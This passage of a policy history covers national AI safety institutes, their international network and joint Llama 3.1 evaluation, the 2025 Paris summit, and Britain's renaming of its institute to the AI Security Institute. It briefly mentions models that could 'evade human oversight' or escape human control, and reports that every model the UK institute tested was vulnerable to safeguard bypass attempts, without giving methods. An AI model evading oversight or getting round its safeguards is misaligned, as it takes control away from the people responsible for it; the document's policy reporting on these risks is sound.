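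The dispute continued in July 2026, when the same researchers again called for a regulator that could compel access, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The following month, AI minister Kanishka Narayan said that stricter rules could follow if voluntary testing no longer protected the public, according to McCann's *Could the UK Tighten AI Regulation?* (2026).

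### Five governments, five versions

Governments that followed Britain and the United States set up their own institutes but gave them different tasks. Araujo et al. and CSIS both surveyed the new institutes in autumn 2024, when several were still hiring.

| Feature | Japan | Singapore | South Korea | Canada | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated scope | Surveys, evaluation methods, standards; no research and development of its own | Research, with a turn towards safety and evaluations | Safety research, labelling AI content, standards | Evaluations | Regulation, codes of practice, evaluations |
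| Legal powers | None | None | None planned | None planned | Enforces the AI Act |
| Access to models | Draws on other institutes' tests | Tested an open Meta model | Not settled | Probably through British and American partners | Developers must supply documentation, with duties phased in |
| Money and staff | Budget unclear | $37 million to set up its host centre in 2022 | Budget under discussion in May 2024 | C$50 million, period unspecified | €46.5 million to set up; about 50 staff expected in the safety unit |
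| Reporting line | A technology agency under the economy ministry | A research centre at Nanyang Technological University | ETRI, a state-funded research institute | Federal government | European Commission |
| Publication | Business guidelines, matched to NIST's | A public testing toolkit, Moonshot | Not settled | No public updates by October 2024 | Codes of practice |

Japan set up its institute as a coordinator that would gather knowledge from companies, universities and other countries' institutes. Japan had led the G7's Hiroshima Process on AI rules in 2023, and its government wanted to strengthen the business environment at home. Its guidelines for business already matched NIST's risk framework, which helps companies that sell in both Japan and the United States. A coordinating institute needs fewer engineers than the British one and no early access to models.

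Singapore gave an existing research centre the additional title of AI safety institute. This was quick, and it put the institute inside a university instead of a ministry. Araujo and colleagues could not tell how much the centre's work had changed with the new title.

In Seoul, science minister Lee Jong-ho placed the Korean institute at ETRI, an electronics research institute, according to Daum's *Korea to establish AI safety institute at ETRI*. Lee spoke of watermarks for AI-generated content and of international standards, which suits a country with large electronics exporters. The Asia Business Daily described the planned institute as a way to secure leadership in the AI race as well as to limit harm. Because the AI Basic Law had stalled, the institute would begin without the legal framework the government had wanted for it.

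Canada's deputy prime minister announced the country's institute in April 2024 in a speech about "securing Canada's AI advantage", so Canada too presented safety as part of an economic plan. It signed a partnership with Britain the next month. Araujo and colleagues doubted that Canada had the staff or the access to companies to lead on testing by itself.

The EU worked in the opposite order, starting with a law and then creating an office to carry it out. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, and developers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them, control their risks and report incidents. The AI Office had until May 2025 to produce codes of practice that explain how to comply. A company that follows a code can rely on it to show compliance, while one that does not must prove compliance in some more burdensome way. None of the other four had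 comparable leverage over a developer that refused to cooperate.

### Is there a standard model?

Araujo and colleagues grouped the British, American and Japanese bodies as a "first wave" whose three functions were research, standards and cooperation. They put evaluations at the centre of all three, because a test can serve as a research method, become the basis of a standard, and give governments a common language.

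This description fits Britain best. According to the study, only the UK institute had published significant work on evaluations. The American institute had detailed plans, and Japan's had ruled out research and development. The three institutes shared a purpose and lacked legal powers, but had less in common in how they worked. This matters for any later claim that politicians "changed" the model, because the institutes hardly had a fixed one in 2024.

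The study predicted diminishing returns as more institutes ran similar general tests, and suggested that countries specialize. Japan and the Netherlands, which make equipment and parts for the chip industry, could work on controls over computing power, while countries with many AI researchers could concentrate on new science. The study also predicted a second wave of institutes that would give more weight to innovation and the benefits of AI, perhaps starting with France, which was preparing its own evaluation body. It said these institutes might appeal to developing countries, but warned that the French summit could divert attention from safety.

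The number of institutes kept growing. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* counts Germany, Brazil, Israel and China among the later founders and warns of a patchwork of overlapping tests. The Network was supposed to prevent such a patchwork. Korean diplomats had used the word "patchwork" about regulation in 2024.

### The Network's first meeting

The Network met for the first time in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, with the US institute as its first chair. Its ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya was a member although it had not signed the Seoul statement, which Germany and Italy had signed without becoming members. CSIS noted that neither Kenya nor Australia had yet said whether it would set up an institute.

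In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes chose four priorities:

- research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI;
- common practices for testing, including joint exercises;
- shared ways of interpreting test results;
- inclusion of countries at all levels of development, by giving them information and technical tools.

The last of these applied Seoul's theme of inclusivity to the institutes' work. Members also agreed that risk assessments should have six qualities, including transparency and reproducibility, but postponed deciding on a method.

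The money went to a narrower subject. Governments and foundations pledged "more than $11 million" for research on the risks of synthetic content, such as deepfakes, sexual images of children and fraud by impersonation. In its fact sheet on the launch, NIST lists the pledges:

| Source | Pledge (US dollars) |
|---|---|
| United States, through its aid agency USAID | 3.8 million |
| Australia | 1.42 million a year |
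| South Korea | 1.8 million a year for four years |
| Knight Foundation | 3 million |
| AI Safety Fund | 1 million |
| Omidyar Network | 250,000 |

These add up to about $11.3 million with one year of Korean money, or $16.7 million with all four years. But the American share was for safe AI in developing countries, and research on synthetic content was only one of its uses. Deepfakes were a sensible first subject for such a mixed group, because every member had the problem and studying it did not depend on early access to unreleased models. The choice also gave some attention to existing harms, as critics of the Bletchley summit had asked.

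### The first joint test

Before the meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, to see whether they would get the same results. Meta had released the model openly, so the institutes didn't need the company's permission. They chose old public tests on which good models already scored near the top. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the exercise.

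On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The Americans and Singaporeans used the same examples. The American score was 96.4%, the British 94.8% and the Singaporean 89.9%. The teams then compared code and transcripts, and traced the gap to how their software picked the final answer from the model's text and to limits on how long the model could reason. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

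For a reading test called SQuAD 2.0, which includes questions that the text cannot answer, the teams deliberately wrote different prompts. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision *P* (how much of the model's answer is right) and recall *R* (how much of the right answer it gives):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

| Team | Prompting | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning, no examples | 82.7 ± 0.3 |
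| Singapore | Basic instructions, four examples | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | Basic instructions, no examples | 73.3 ± 0.4 |

The gap between the American and British scores is more than twenty times the larger of the two stated margins of error. Those margins cover chance variation within one team's method, not differences between methods. If governments had agreed to treat a score of 80 as a danger threshold, the same model would have crossed it in the American test but not in the British one. The ministers at Seoul wanted thresholds within nine months, and this small exercise shows how much technical agreement they would need first.

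The US team also ran a test in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages with little training text, such as Yoruba and Swahili. All the worked examples were in English, which may have contributed to the gap. Native speakers from other member countries could write better examples, which was the clearest practical argument for broad membership.

### What the American election put in doubt

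Donald Trump had won the presidency two weeks before the meeting, on a party platform that promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI. Congress had not passed a law authorizing the US institute. CSIS reported that companies including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had asked Congress in October to do so before the end of the year. The companies argued that other countries were building institutes and that legislation would give NIST's role more certainty. Biden's budget request for 2025 included a further $47.7 million for the institute and related work on AI standards and testing, but Congress had not yet approved the money.

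If the US government lost interest, the Network's other members would find it harder to get access to the most important models. Most leading developers were American, the Seoul commitments directed them to their home government, and Meta had already said it preferred the US institute as its tester.

The US institute used the San Francisco meeting to announce a taskforce on AI and national security, with members from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the National Security Agency. The taskforce would test models for nuclear, biological, cyber and military risks, and its stated aims included keeping America's lead in AI. A Republican administration might well want to keep this work. It was less likely to want to chair an international network with "safety" in its name, and the incoming commerce secretary could give up the chairmanship without asking Congress.

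## The Paris summit, February 2025

France hosted the third AI summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. Donald Trump had been president for three weeks, and the US center still chaired the Network. Ministers at Seoul had hoped to have proposals on risk thresholds ready for this meeting. Instead, the summit produced investment announcements, two new international projects, and a statement that the American and British governments declined to sign.

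### Why France called it an "Action" summit

Seven months before the summit, Anne Bouverot, President Emmanuel Macron's special envoy for it, explained to the Washington AI Network (2024) why its title used "action" rather than "safety". She said the word "safety" "has a tendency to focus on the risks", which keeps people from being "on the front foot", while "action" would show that governments were "not just meeting to meet". France wanted no new voluntary commitments from companies but would review those they had already made. Bouverot's main goal was public-interest AI, meaning help with computing power, data and training for countries with little AI industry.

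Bouverot did not want to end testing, and she expected the network of institutes to continue. She thought governments should publish their test results on subjects such as privacy and language ability, and keep only national security tests secret. This would have been more open than the practice of the UK institute, which published a selection of its findings.

France also wanted investment. On 5 February Bouverot told French deputies that the summit had a clear economic aim, to put France and Europe on the world map of AI, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu, Commission des affaires étrangères* (2025). France's "third way" between the United States and China relied on its researchers and on open-source models, which were often smaller and more specialized than American ones. Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in France, and European Commission president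 Ursula von der Leyen announced a €200 billion fund for Europe. Macron also used the slogan "plug, baby, plug" to promote French nuclear electricity to companies building data centres, according to the Associated Press' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025).

The two new projects matched this wider agenda. One was a foundation for public-interest AI. The chairman of the deputies' committee put its budget at €2.5 billion over five years. The other was a coalition on AI's environmental impact. It started with 91 partners, including 37 technology companies and ten countries, according to the French Ministry for Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025). Safety remained on the agenda as part of "trust in AI", one of five themes. The others were the public interest, the future of work, innovation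 and culture, and global governance.

### The three summit texts compared

Officials circulated the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) three days before the summit. Its safety paragraph is almost identical to the one governments adopted. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) collects the three Seoul texts, and the UK government published the Bletchley Declaration.

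| Subject | Bletchley, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe risk | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" from misuse or problems of control | Help with chemical or biological weapons; models that "evade human oversight" | None; only "risks of AI to information integrity" |
| Testing | Developers to ensure safety, including "through evaluations" | Outside evaluations, shared datasets, common testing guidelines | None; "audit" is one item in a list of support for public-interest AI |
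| Institutes | None named; "public sector capability" | Support for efforts to "create or expand" them, and for a network | None |
| Risk thresholds | None | Proposals wanted before the Paris summit | None |
| Companies | "Particularly strong responsibility" | Sixteen sign separate safety commitments | Signatories "note the voluntary commitments" |

The Paris statement has one paragraph on safety, which is three sentences long. In it, the signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on AI safety and promised to keep working on information integrity and transparency. Ministers at Seoul had written six paragraphs on safety. The Paris signatories gave more attention to digital divides, jobs, energy and market concentration.

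*Leaked*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, pointed out before the summit that the thresholds had been dropped, with no plan for developing them later. It blamed Bouverot, who had called catastrophic risks "science fiction" and said there was "no evidence" for them. That was a strange position for France, because its minister had joined the Seoul statement, which named such risks and asked for more data on them. After the summit, Bouverot (2025) did include "a loss of control" among the concerns AI raises.

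These omissions did not remove any of the institutes' powers or tasks. But the Network had drawn its mission statement from the Seoul text, and the Paris statement contained nothing new on testing that it could use.

### The safety report and the company frameworks

Two pieces of work from the earlier summits were due in Paris. The first was the final International AI Safety Report, the review of the science that governments had commissioned at Bletchley. Yoshua Bengio's team finished it in time. The Paris statement does not mention the report, though it mentions a scientific panel that the United Nations had yet to set up. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, attended the summit. He wrote in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence and security think tank RUSI, that the organizers relegated discussion of the report to a back room.

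A friendlier account, AI for Good's *AI Action Summit report*, described the safety report by Bengio's team as "somewhat out of kilter" with a summit that wanted "tools not rules". The contrast is hard to follow, since the team had summarized evidence and proposed no rules.

The second was the set of safety frameworks that sixteen companies had promised at Seoul to publish before the French summit. According to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, the official programme contained no follow-up on them. Ó hÉigeartaigh reported that companies' frameworks and new findings on security threats were presented at hurriedly organized events in hotels around the city. Bouverot had said France would take stock of existing commitments, but it did not do so publicly for this one. Governments at the official summit therefore did not question any company that had missed the deadline.

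### Did Paris abandon safety?

Ó hÉigeartaigh thought the organizers had "not so much deprioritised as excised" discussions of risk. In Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights a Shifting Policy Landscape*, the political scientist Rob Reich saw a major shift from risk and safety towards opportunity and national self-interest. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity", according to CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit*.

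The organizers responded that the earlier agenda had been too narrow. According to the AI Action Summit's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, they had involved more than 700 stakeholders in five working groups and consulted 800 companies and civil society organizations. Many of these respondents wanted a say in how AI is designed and governed, rather than to be "passive consumers" of it. Bouverot doubted that red teaming and frontier models meant much to ordinary citizens, and preferred to talk about detecting cancer or improving schools. Others also favored a wider agenda. Pouget (2024), in *France’s AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*, saw an opening for France but warned that it first had to "hone its alternative vision". After the event, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *Expert Comment*, called the turn away from safety rhetoric a "welcome shift".

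The organizers had a good case for adding subjects, since most countries have no company that builds frontier models, but they could have done so without dropping the thresholds or sidelining the report. The Seoul hosts had widened the agenda without weakening the commitments on safety. Paris also did little about the present harms that critics of Bletchley had wanted governments to tackle. Ó hÉigeartaigh found discussion of them "notably muted", and Transformer criticized the statement for mentioning workers and energy without meaningfully addressing the harms in either area.

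Ó hÉigeartaigh did not want the next summit, in India, to return to the Bletchley agenda. He thought mixing extreme risks with inclusion and economic growth would weaken work on all three. He proposed that the British and American institutes lead separate, narrower work on security risks and later bring in allies. He expected the US government to accept this more readily than broad regulation.

### Vance's speech

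Vice President JD Vance spoke on the second day. "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," he said, explaining that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" (Nover, 2025, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*). He said the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", according to the full speech published in The Spectator's *Read*. Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists his four priorities: keeping American AI the world's gold standard, avoiding excessive regulation, removing ideological bias from AI, and making sure AI helps workers.

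Vance mainly criticized regulation, especially Europe's. Taken literally, his argument did not apply to the US center, which regulated nobody. But he used "safety" as a label for an attitude he rejected, and the center still had that word in its name. He also suspected that calls for safety rules served big technology companies. Wildeford replied in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* that those companies mostly lobby against regulation.

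Macron's position was closer to Vance's than coverage of a transatlantic clash suggested. According to DW, Macron also called for less red tape in his closing address, though he argued that some regulation was necessary for people to trust AI.

### Why the United States and Britain did not sign

About 60 governments signed the statement, including China's. The United States gave no reason for refusing, the Law Gazette reported, so every explanation of its decision is an inference or comes from unnamed people. Many observers pointed to the language on diversity and inclusion, which the new administration opposed. A source close to the organizers said the refusal was expected because of American resistance to strict regulation, according to PYMNTS.

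The Times reported during the summit that Washington had insisted on a text without references to existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. If so, France met only the first condition, since the circulated text refers to the United Nations several times and includes a section on energy. The American demand is another possible explanation for the omission of catastrophic risk, although Bouverot had been steering the summit away from the subject since before the American election.

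The British government said it agreed with much of the statement but did not sign because it felt the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025) reported that Downing Street also said the text did not reflect its position on "opportunity and security". Five months later the minister Twycross (2025) repeated the points about governance and national security almost word for word in a letter to a member of the House of Lords.

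Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what in the statement the British government disagreed with. The government's objection on national security is fair, because the statement does not cover the subject. Its objection on governance is less convincing, because Britain's own Bletchley Declaration was no clearer about who should govern AI.

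Many people suspected that Britain was following the United States. A government source denied this to The Guardian, and the prime minister's spokesperson claimed not to know the American position. But an unnamed Labour MP told the newspaper that Britain had little choice "but to be downstream of US", and saw a risk that OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic would cut off the UK institute's access to their latest models. This was one MP's opinion, but the risk was real because the institute needed the consent of companies that answered to a government hostile to the word "safety". Britain did, however, join the summit's coalition on sustainable AI, even though the environment was reportedly one of the subjects Washington wanted to keep out.

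RUSI's article on an AI safety winter gives a more flattering reading, that Britain was defending the legacy of Bletchley. Its technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". But when the government explained its refusal, it spoke only of national security, not loss of control.

### France's own institute

Clara Chappaz, France's minister for AI, launched the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) on 31 January 2025, ten days before the Paris summit, whose statement did not mention safety institutes. De Giovanni (2025) writes in *The AI Race* that France had fulfilled a commitment made at the Seoul summit. This slightly overstates what was agreed, since the leaders in Seoul had supported such efforts without requiring them.

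INESIA brings together organizations that already existed, as Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025) noted. LNE (2025) names its four members:

- ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency;
- Inria, the national institute for computer science research;
- LNE itself, a measurement laboratory that had carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems;
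- PEReN, a government team that gives regulators technical help with digital services.

Two offices lead INESIA: the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security and the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise. This arrangement let France start with experienced testers, but it makes INESIA more of a coordinator than a single laboratory like the UK institute. *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), by France's Comité interministériel de l’Intelligence artificielle, called INESIA a first in Europe, although the UK institute was more than a year older.

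The institute's name combines evaluation and security, which matches how its work is divided. LNE lists three missions: evaluating models' reliability and performance, securing advanced models, and supporting regulation. The first suits a measurement laboratory and a directorate that wants businesses to adopt AI, while the second suits the cybersecurity agency and the defence secretariat. Chappaz said at the launch that the institute would help people "use AI in confidence", according to InDiplomacy. British ministers had justified their taskforce in similar terms in April 2023.

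The French name is also more ambiguous than its English translation, because *sécurité* can mean either safety or security. De Giovanni calls INESIA an "AI safety institute" in one place and an institute for "AI security" in another. English has a separate word for each meaning, and on 14 February, three days after declining to sign in Paris, the British government chose "security" for its own institute.

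## Britain replaces "safety" with "security", February 2025

On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit closed, Peter Kyle told the Munich Security Conference that he was renaming the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He did not need a vote in Parliament, and the initials AISI stayed the same. Kyle and his department explained the decision in a press release and the speech on 14 February, then in a letter to an MP and a written statement to Parliament on 24 February. All four list much the same new partners and tasks, but they differ on whether the institute was giving anything up.

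### What Kyle announced

The most concrete change was a new criminal misuse team, which would do research jointly with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists AI-generated images of child sexual abuse as one of the team's subjects. Earlier that month, ministers had announced that they would make it illegal to own AI tools optimized to produce such images. The new team widened the institute's scope, because its founders had meant it to study frontier models, and a tool for making abuse images need not be one.

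The institute would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's research arm. Kyle said in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* that the two would assess the "dual-use scientific capabilities" of frontier models, meaning knowledge with both civilian and military uses. The department also listed two cyber partners, the National Cyber Security Centre and the Laboratory for AI Security Research. It is unclear how much of this was new. Ian Hogarth, still the institute's chair, spoke of a "deepening partnership" with the national security community, which implies one already existed.

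Kyle had also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not their developers release them openly. He opened the speech with the surprise caused by DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and praised American companies for taking security seriously, so he probably had Chinese models in mind, though he did not say so.

In his letter to Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) repeated most of the speech and added a paragraph on where work on bias would go instead. He made similar points in the written statement, *AI Security Institute*.

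| Subject | Press release | Munich speech | Letter | Written statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity | Work "won't change", with a "renewed focus" | Staff "squarely focused" on the most serious risks | New name "better reflects" the focus on security | Priorities that staff "have always focussed on" |
| Bias and freedom of speech | Institute "will not focus on" them | Staff "are not looking into" free speech or "deciding what counts as bias" | Institute "will not focus on" them; the department handles them elsewhere | Work "doesn't centre on" them; the department handles them elsewhere |
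| Loss of control | Absent | In scope; "would be catastrophic" | Risks "from the models themselves" | Risks "from the models themselves" |
| Criminal misuse team | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Models from any country, open or closed | Absent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who sees the results | Policymakers | Allies, not the public | Policymakers | Allies |

### How the explanation shifted

On the first day, the department presented the rename as a change of direction. National security and protection from crime would "become founding principles" of British AI policy "from today". Ten days later, in the *AI Security Institute* statement, Kyle wrote that national security would "continue to be" a driving principle and that these had always been the institute's priorities. The wording on bias softened in the same way, from saying the institute would not focus on it to saying the institute's work did not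 centre on it.

The later version fits the record less well. The institute's founding paper listed bias and discrimination among the subjects of its tests. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that Rishi Sunak had promised work on "all the risks", from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the most extreme. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, noted that the institute had also invited grant applications on such topics. These subjects were part of the institute's remit, though they may never have taken up much of the staff's time.

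Meyer also thought that the institute no longer appeared to be studying whether AI could escape human control. That was a reasonable conclusion from the press release, which doesn't mention the subject, but he published before Kyle spoke in Munich. Kyle said there that the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control, and that losing control of advanced systems "must be avoided at all costs". Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* described the job even more narrowly, as countering cyber threats, although the department's first example was chemical and biological weapons.

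Some of this confusion comes from the word "security". Under the department's 2023 definitions, a chatbot that helps someone make a chemical weapon was a safety problem, yet in 2025 Kyle used that case to explain why the institute needed "security" in its name. According to the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), security often implies an adversary, while safety covers harm in general, including harm from things that are faulty. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a proposal for clearer Chinese terminology, uses the British rename to show that the two English words are not interchangeable, although Chinese uses *anquan* for both. If security requires an adversary, then weapons, hacking and fraud belong under the new name, but loss of control, which Kyle kept in scope, mostly does not, because the danger comes from the system itself.

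Kyle's remark about secrecy in his Munich speech could have mattered more than the institute's new name. After describing his instruction to test models from every country, he said "we can't discuss these results publicly" but promised to share them with allies. If he meant all test results, the institute would have lost its freedom to publish. He probably meant something narrower, because he disclosed in the same speech that every model the institute had tested was vulnerable to attempts to bypass its safeguards, and the institute had been withholding sensitive results since its first year. In the written statement, he kept the promise to allies but left out the remark about the public.

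### Why the government did it

Kyle's own documents contain evidence of two motives for the change: economic growth and a belief that "security" described the work better. The evidence for a third motive, relations with the Trump administration, comes from timing and unnamed sources.

Of the explanations for the change, Labour's growth programme is the easiest to document, because the department put "unleash growth" in the title of its press release. A month earlier, on 13 January, the government had endorsed the AI Opportunities Action Plan, Matt Clifford's recommendations on infrastructure, skills and adoption. Clifford had helped organize the Bletchley summit. Hogan Lovells' *Unpacking the UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan* described a shift in tone from "safety and risk" to "opportunity and growth". Kyle argued in Munich that businesses would use AI only if they could trust it, so reducing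 the risks would help the economy.

But the growth programme does not explain the new name. In its response to the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), Labour agreed to "support and grow" the AI Safety Institute, under that name, and to expand its research on evaluations, foundational safety and "societal resilience". Ministers dropped "safety" from the name a month later.

Many commentators attributed the rename to Washington's influence. Axios (2025), which had the news from its sources the day before, mentioned it alongside Vance's remark in Paris about "hand-wringing about safety". It also noted that Representative Jay Obernolte planned to reintroduce a bill that would establish a Center for AI Advancement and Reliability, a name for the American institute that omitted "safety". Meyer described a British strategy of "falling into lockstep" with Trump. Queen Mary University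 of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* reported the view that Britain was aligning its positions with the new administration's partly to avoid tariffs.

None of the three cited a British official who connected the rename to the United States. The timing is consistent with a connection, since Britain and the United States had both declined to sign the Paris statement that week. Vance's speech probably did not trigger the rename, because a government agreement with Anthropic signed two days later already used the new name, and renaming a public body usually takes longer than that. Ministers could still have been preparing for Trump since his election in November.

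Kyle's disclaimer about freedom of speech was unprompted by the founding paper, which had not given the institute the job of policing speech. He may have expected part of his audience to suspect safety bodies of censorship. In Paris, Vance had named removing ideological bias from AI as a priority, but British critics could also have suspected censorship, so the disclaimer is only weak evidence that Kyle had American critics in mind.

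The evidence of American influence is more direct for a related decision, the delay of Labour's AI bill. The bill was to make companies' voluntary commitments to testing legally binding, and in November 2024 Kyle had said he would legislate within a year. *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* (Jackson, 2025) summarized Guardian reporting in which anonymous Labour sources said ministers would hold the bill back until at least the summer to please the Trump administration. Onwurah's committee asked the science minister, Patrick Vallance, whether criticism of European regulation by Vance and Elon Musk had led to the delay. The department replied that it still meant to legislate and would consult "in due course". This evidence concerns the bill, and treating it as evidence about the institute's new name would be a stretch. Still, Kyle told the Munich audience that the institute's tests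 were "not a barrier to market access", a reassurance that would have been harder to give while promoting a bill on compulsory testing.

The remaining motive is the one the government stated, that "security" was more accurate. Hogarth said the focus had been on security "from the start". His claim has some support, since the taskforce's first advisory board included national security officials and its testers gave priority to misuse. Ayesha Bhatti of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, agreed with him on this point, though she was a critic who wanted an "AI Solutions Institute" that would promote adoption. In *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*, she wrote that the institute had always concentrated on extreme risks and that the rebrand "achieves little".

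A year later Onwurah asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, why the name had changed. According to the uncorrected transcript in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), Narayan warned that his answer was second-hand. He said AI "increasingly had national security implications" and that he was sure the name also affected the institute's ability to recruit certain kinds of people. "Increasingly" implies a change, which differs from Kyle's account that the work had always been about national security. The point about recruitment is not in any of the four documents from February 2025.

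By July 2025 Kyle had also proposed that the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, move towards national security, defence and sovereignty, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute* (2025). This suggests a real preference for security work, not just a name chosen to please the United States. Ministers most likely believed in the new description and also saw that Washington would welcome it. The documents cannot show which consideration came first.

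### The lost commitment on bias

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute made the main objection on the day. Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quotes him at the greatest length. Birtwistle was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias in AI applications from the institute's scope. He said ministers were abandoning risks they had promised to tackle through the institute, and that it was unclear whether anyone else had a plan for them. He also cited the International AI Safety Report, which treats bias, discrimination and privacy violations as established harms. Kyle cited the same report in his speech, letter and statement, but only for its warning about risks from the models themselves.

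Birtwistle also told The Independent that scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain had shown that neglecting the problem could turn the public against the technology. If so, dropping work on bias would undermine the government's aim of getting people to trust and adopt AI. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organization Full Fact objected that a government which stopped looking at the data used to train models would leave decisions about that data to the largest internet platforms.

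In the letter ten days later, Kyle replied to Onwurah that his department was dealing with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supported new ways of reducing discrimination by AI systems, and through its work on AI assurance, meaning methods of checking that systems are safe to adopt. He did not say that either programme would test frontier models for bias. By November 2025 Narayan was describing the challenge in the past tense, telling an MP that "we ran" it with the equality and data protection regulators and the innovation agency Innovate UK, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The challenge had apparently ended within nine months of Kyle presenting it as an alternative place for the work on bias.

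That left existing regulators, who apply equality and data protection law to AI as they do to anything else. The government had given MPs the same answer in 2023. In February 2026, Onwurah asked Narayan whether the government had finished analysing the gaps between regulators. He said he had not seen a single review covering AI as a whole and could not tell her whether regulators outside his department had done their own. He said ministers had found that some chatbots fell outside the Online Safety Act and that they were closing that gap.

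The institute may have lost little work through the rename. Discrimination had already disappeared from Hogarth's published list of tests in February 2024, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* treats the rename as formalizing an existing, narrower mandate. The same paper argues that dropping these subjects made it harder for affected people to challenge the institute's choices. This seems right, because campaigners could previously cite the founding paper when asking what the institute had found out about bias, but after February 2025 ministers could reply that this was not the institute's job.

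### Defence work and the Anthropic agreement

The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry, responded to the rename with a statement by its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf. She saw the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that Britain was moving towards using frontier AI in its own military and security services. She warned that such models have security weaknesses and that an adversary could extract sensitive data used to train them. She welcomed the possibility that the British institute would investigate these risks, but feared superficial testing that would give the systems "a clean chit before they are ready". She believed proper evaluation had to be independent of partnerships with industry.

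Kyle's documents do not directly address Khlaaf's concern, which was whether a model is reliable enough for a soldier or an intelligence analyst to use. He told Onwurah that the two bodies would assess the dual-use scientific capabilities of advanced AI, meaning what a model could help someone to do, such as design a weapon. On this reading, Khlaaf overestimated what the partnership covered. She was right, though, that testing for one purpose is no substitute for testing for the other, and a minister who wanted to buy a military system could easily confuse the two.

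Her demand for independence from industry is harder to answer, because the government also announced an agreement with Anthropic that day. Kyle and Anthropic's Dario Amodei had signed it on 13 February to explore using AI in public services. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) is voluntary, creates no legal obligations and leaves future procurement open. Most of it concerns helping citizens find government information, advancing science, supporting start-ups and sharing Anthropic's data on how people use its models. But one clause commits the department and the company to continue their research on capabilities and security risks through the institute.

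The same department was therefore courting Anthropic as a supplier and testing its models for dangers. Anthropic later announced that the department had chosen it to help build an assistant for the GOV.UK website, starting with advice for job seekers. This arrangement created a structural conflict of interest, because the institute reported to ministers who had made the company a partner and could be embarrassed by a bad test result. None of this shows that the institute went easier on Anthropic's models, and there is no evidence that the company asked for the new name or received anything in return for accepting it.

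### Money, staff and legal status in 2025

The institute's budget for the financial year 2025–26 was £66 million, about a third more than the yearly average under the original £100 million. In June 2025 the Treasury's spending review promised a further £240 million, to come out of £2 billion for the Action Plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. That sounds like expansion until one divides it by four. DSIT (2025), as the science department abbreviates its name, published the yearly figures in October:

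| Financial year | AI Security Institute (£ million) | ARIA (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025–26 | 66 | 184 |
| 2026–27 | 60 | 220 |
| 2027–28 | 60 | 300 |
| 2028–29 | 60 | 300 |
| 2029–30 | 60 | 400 |

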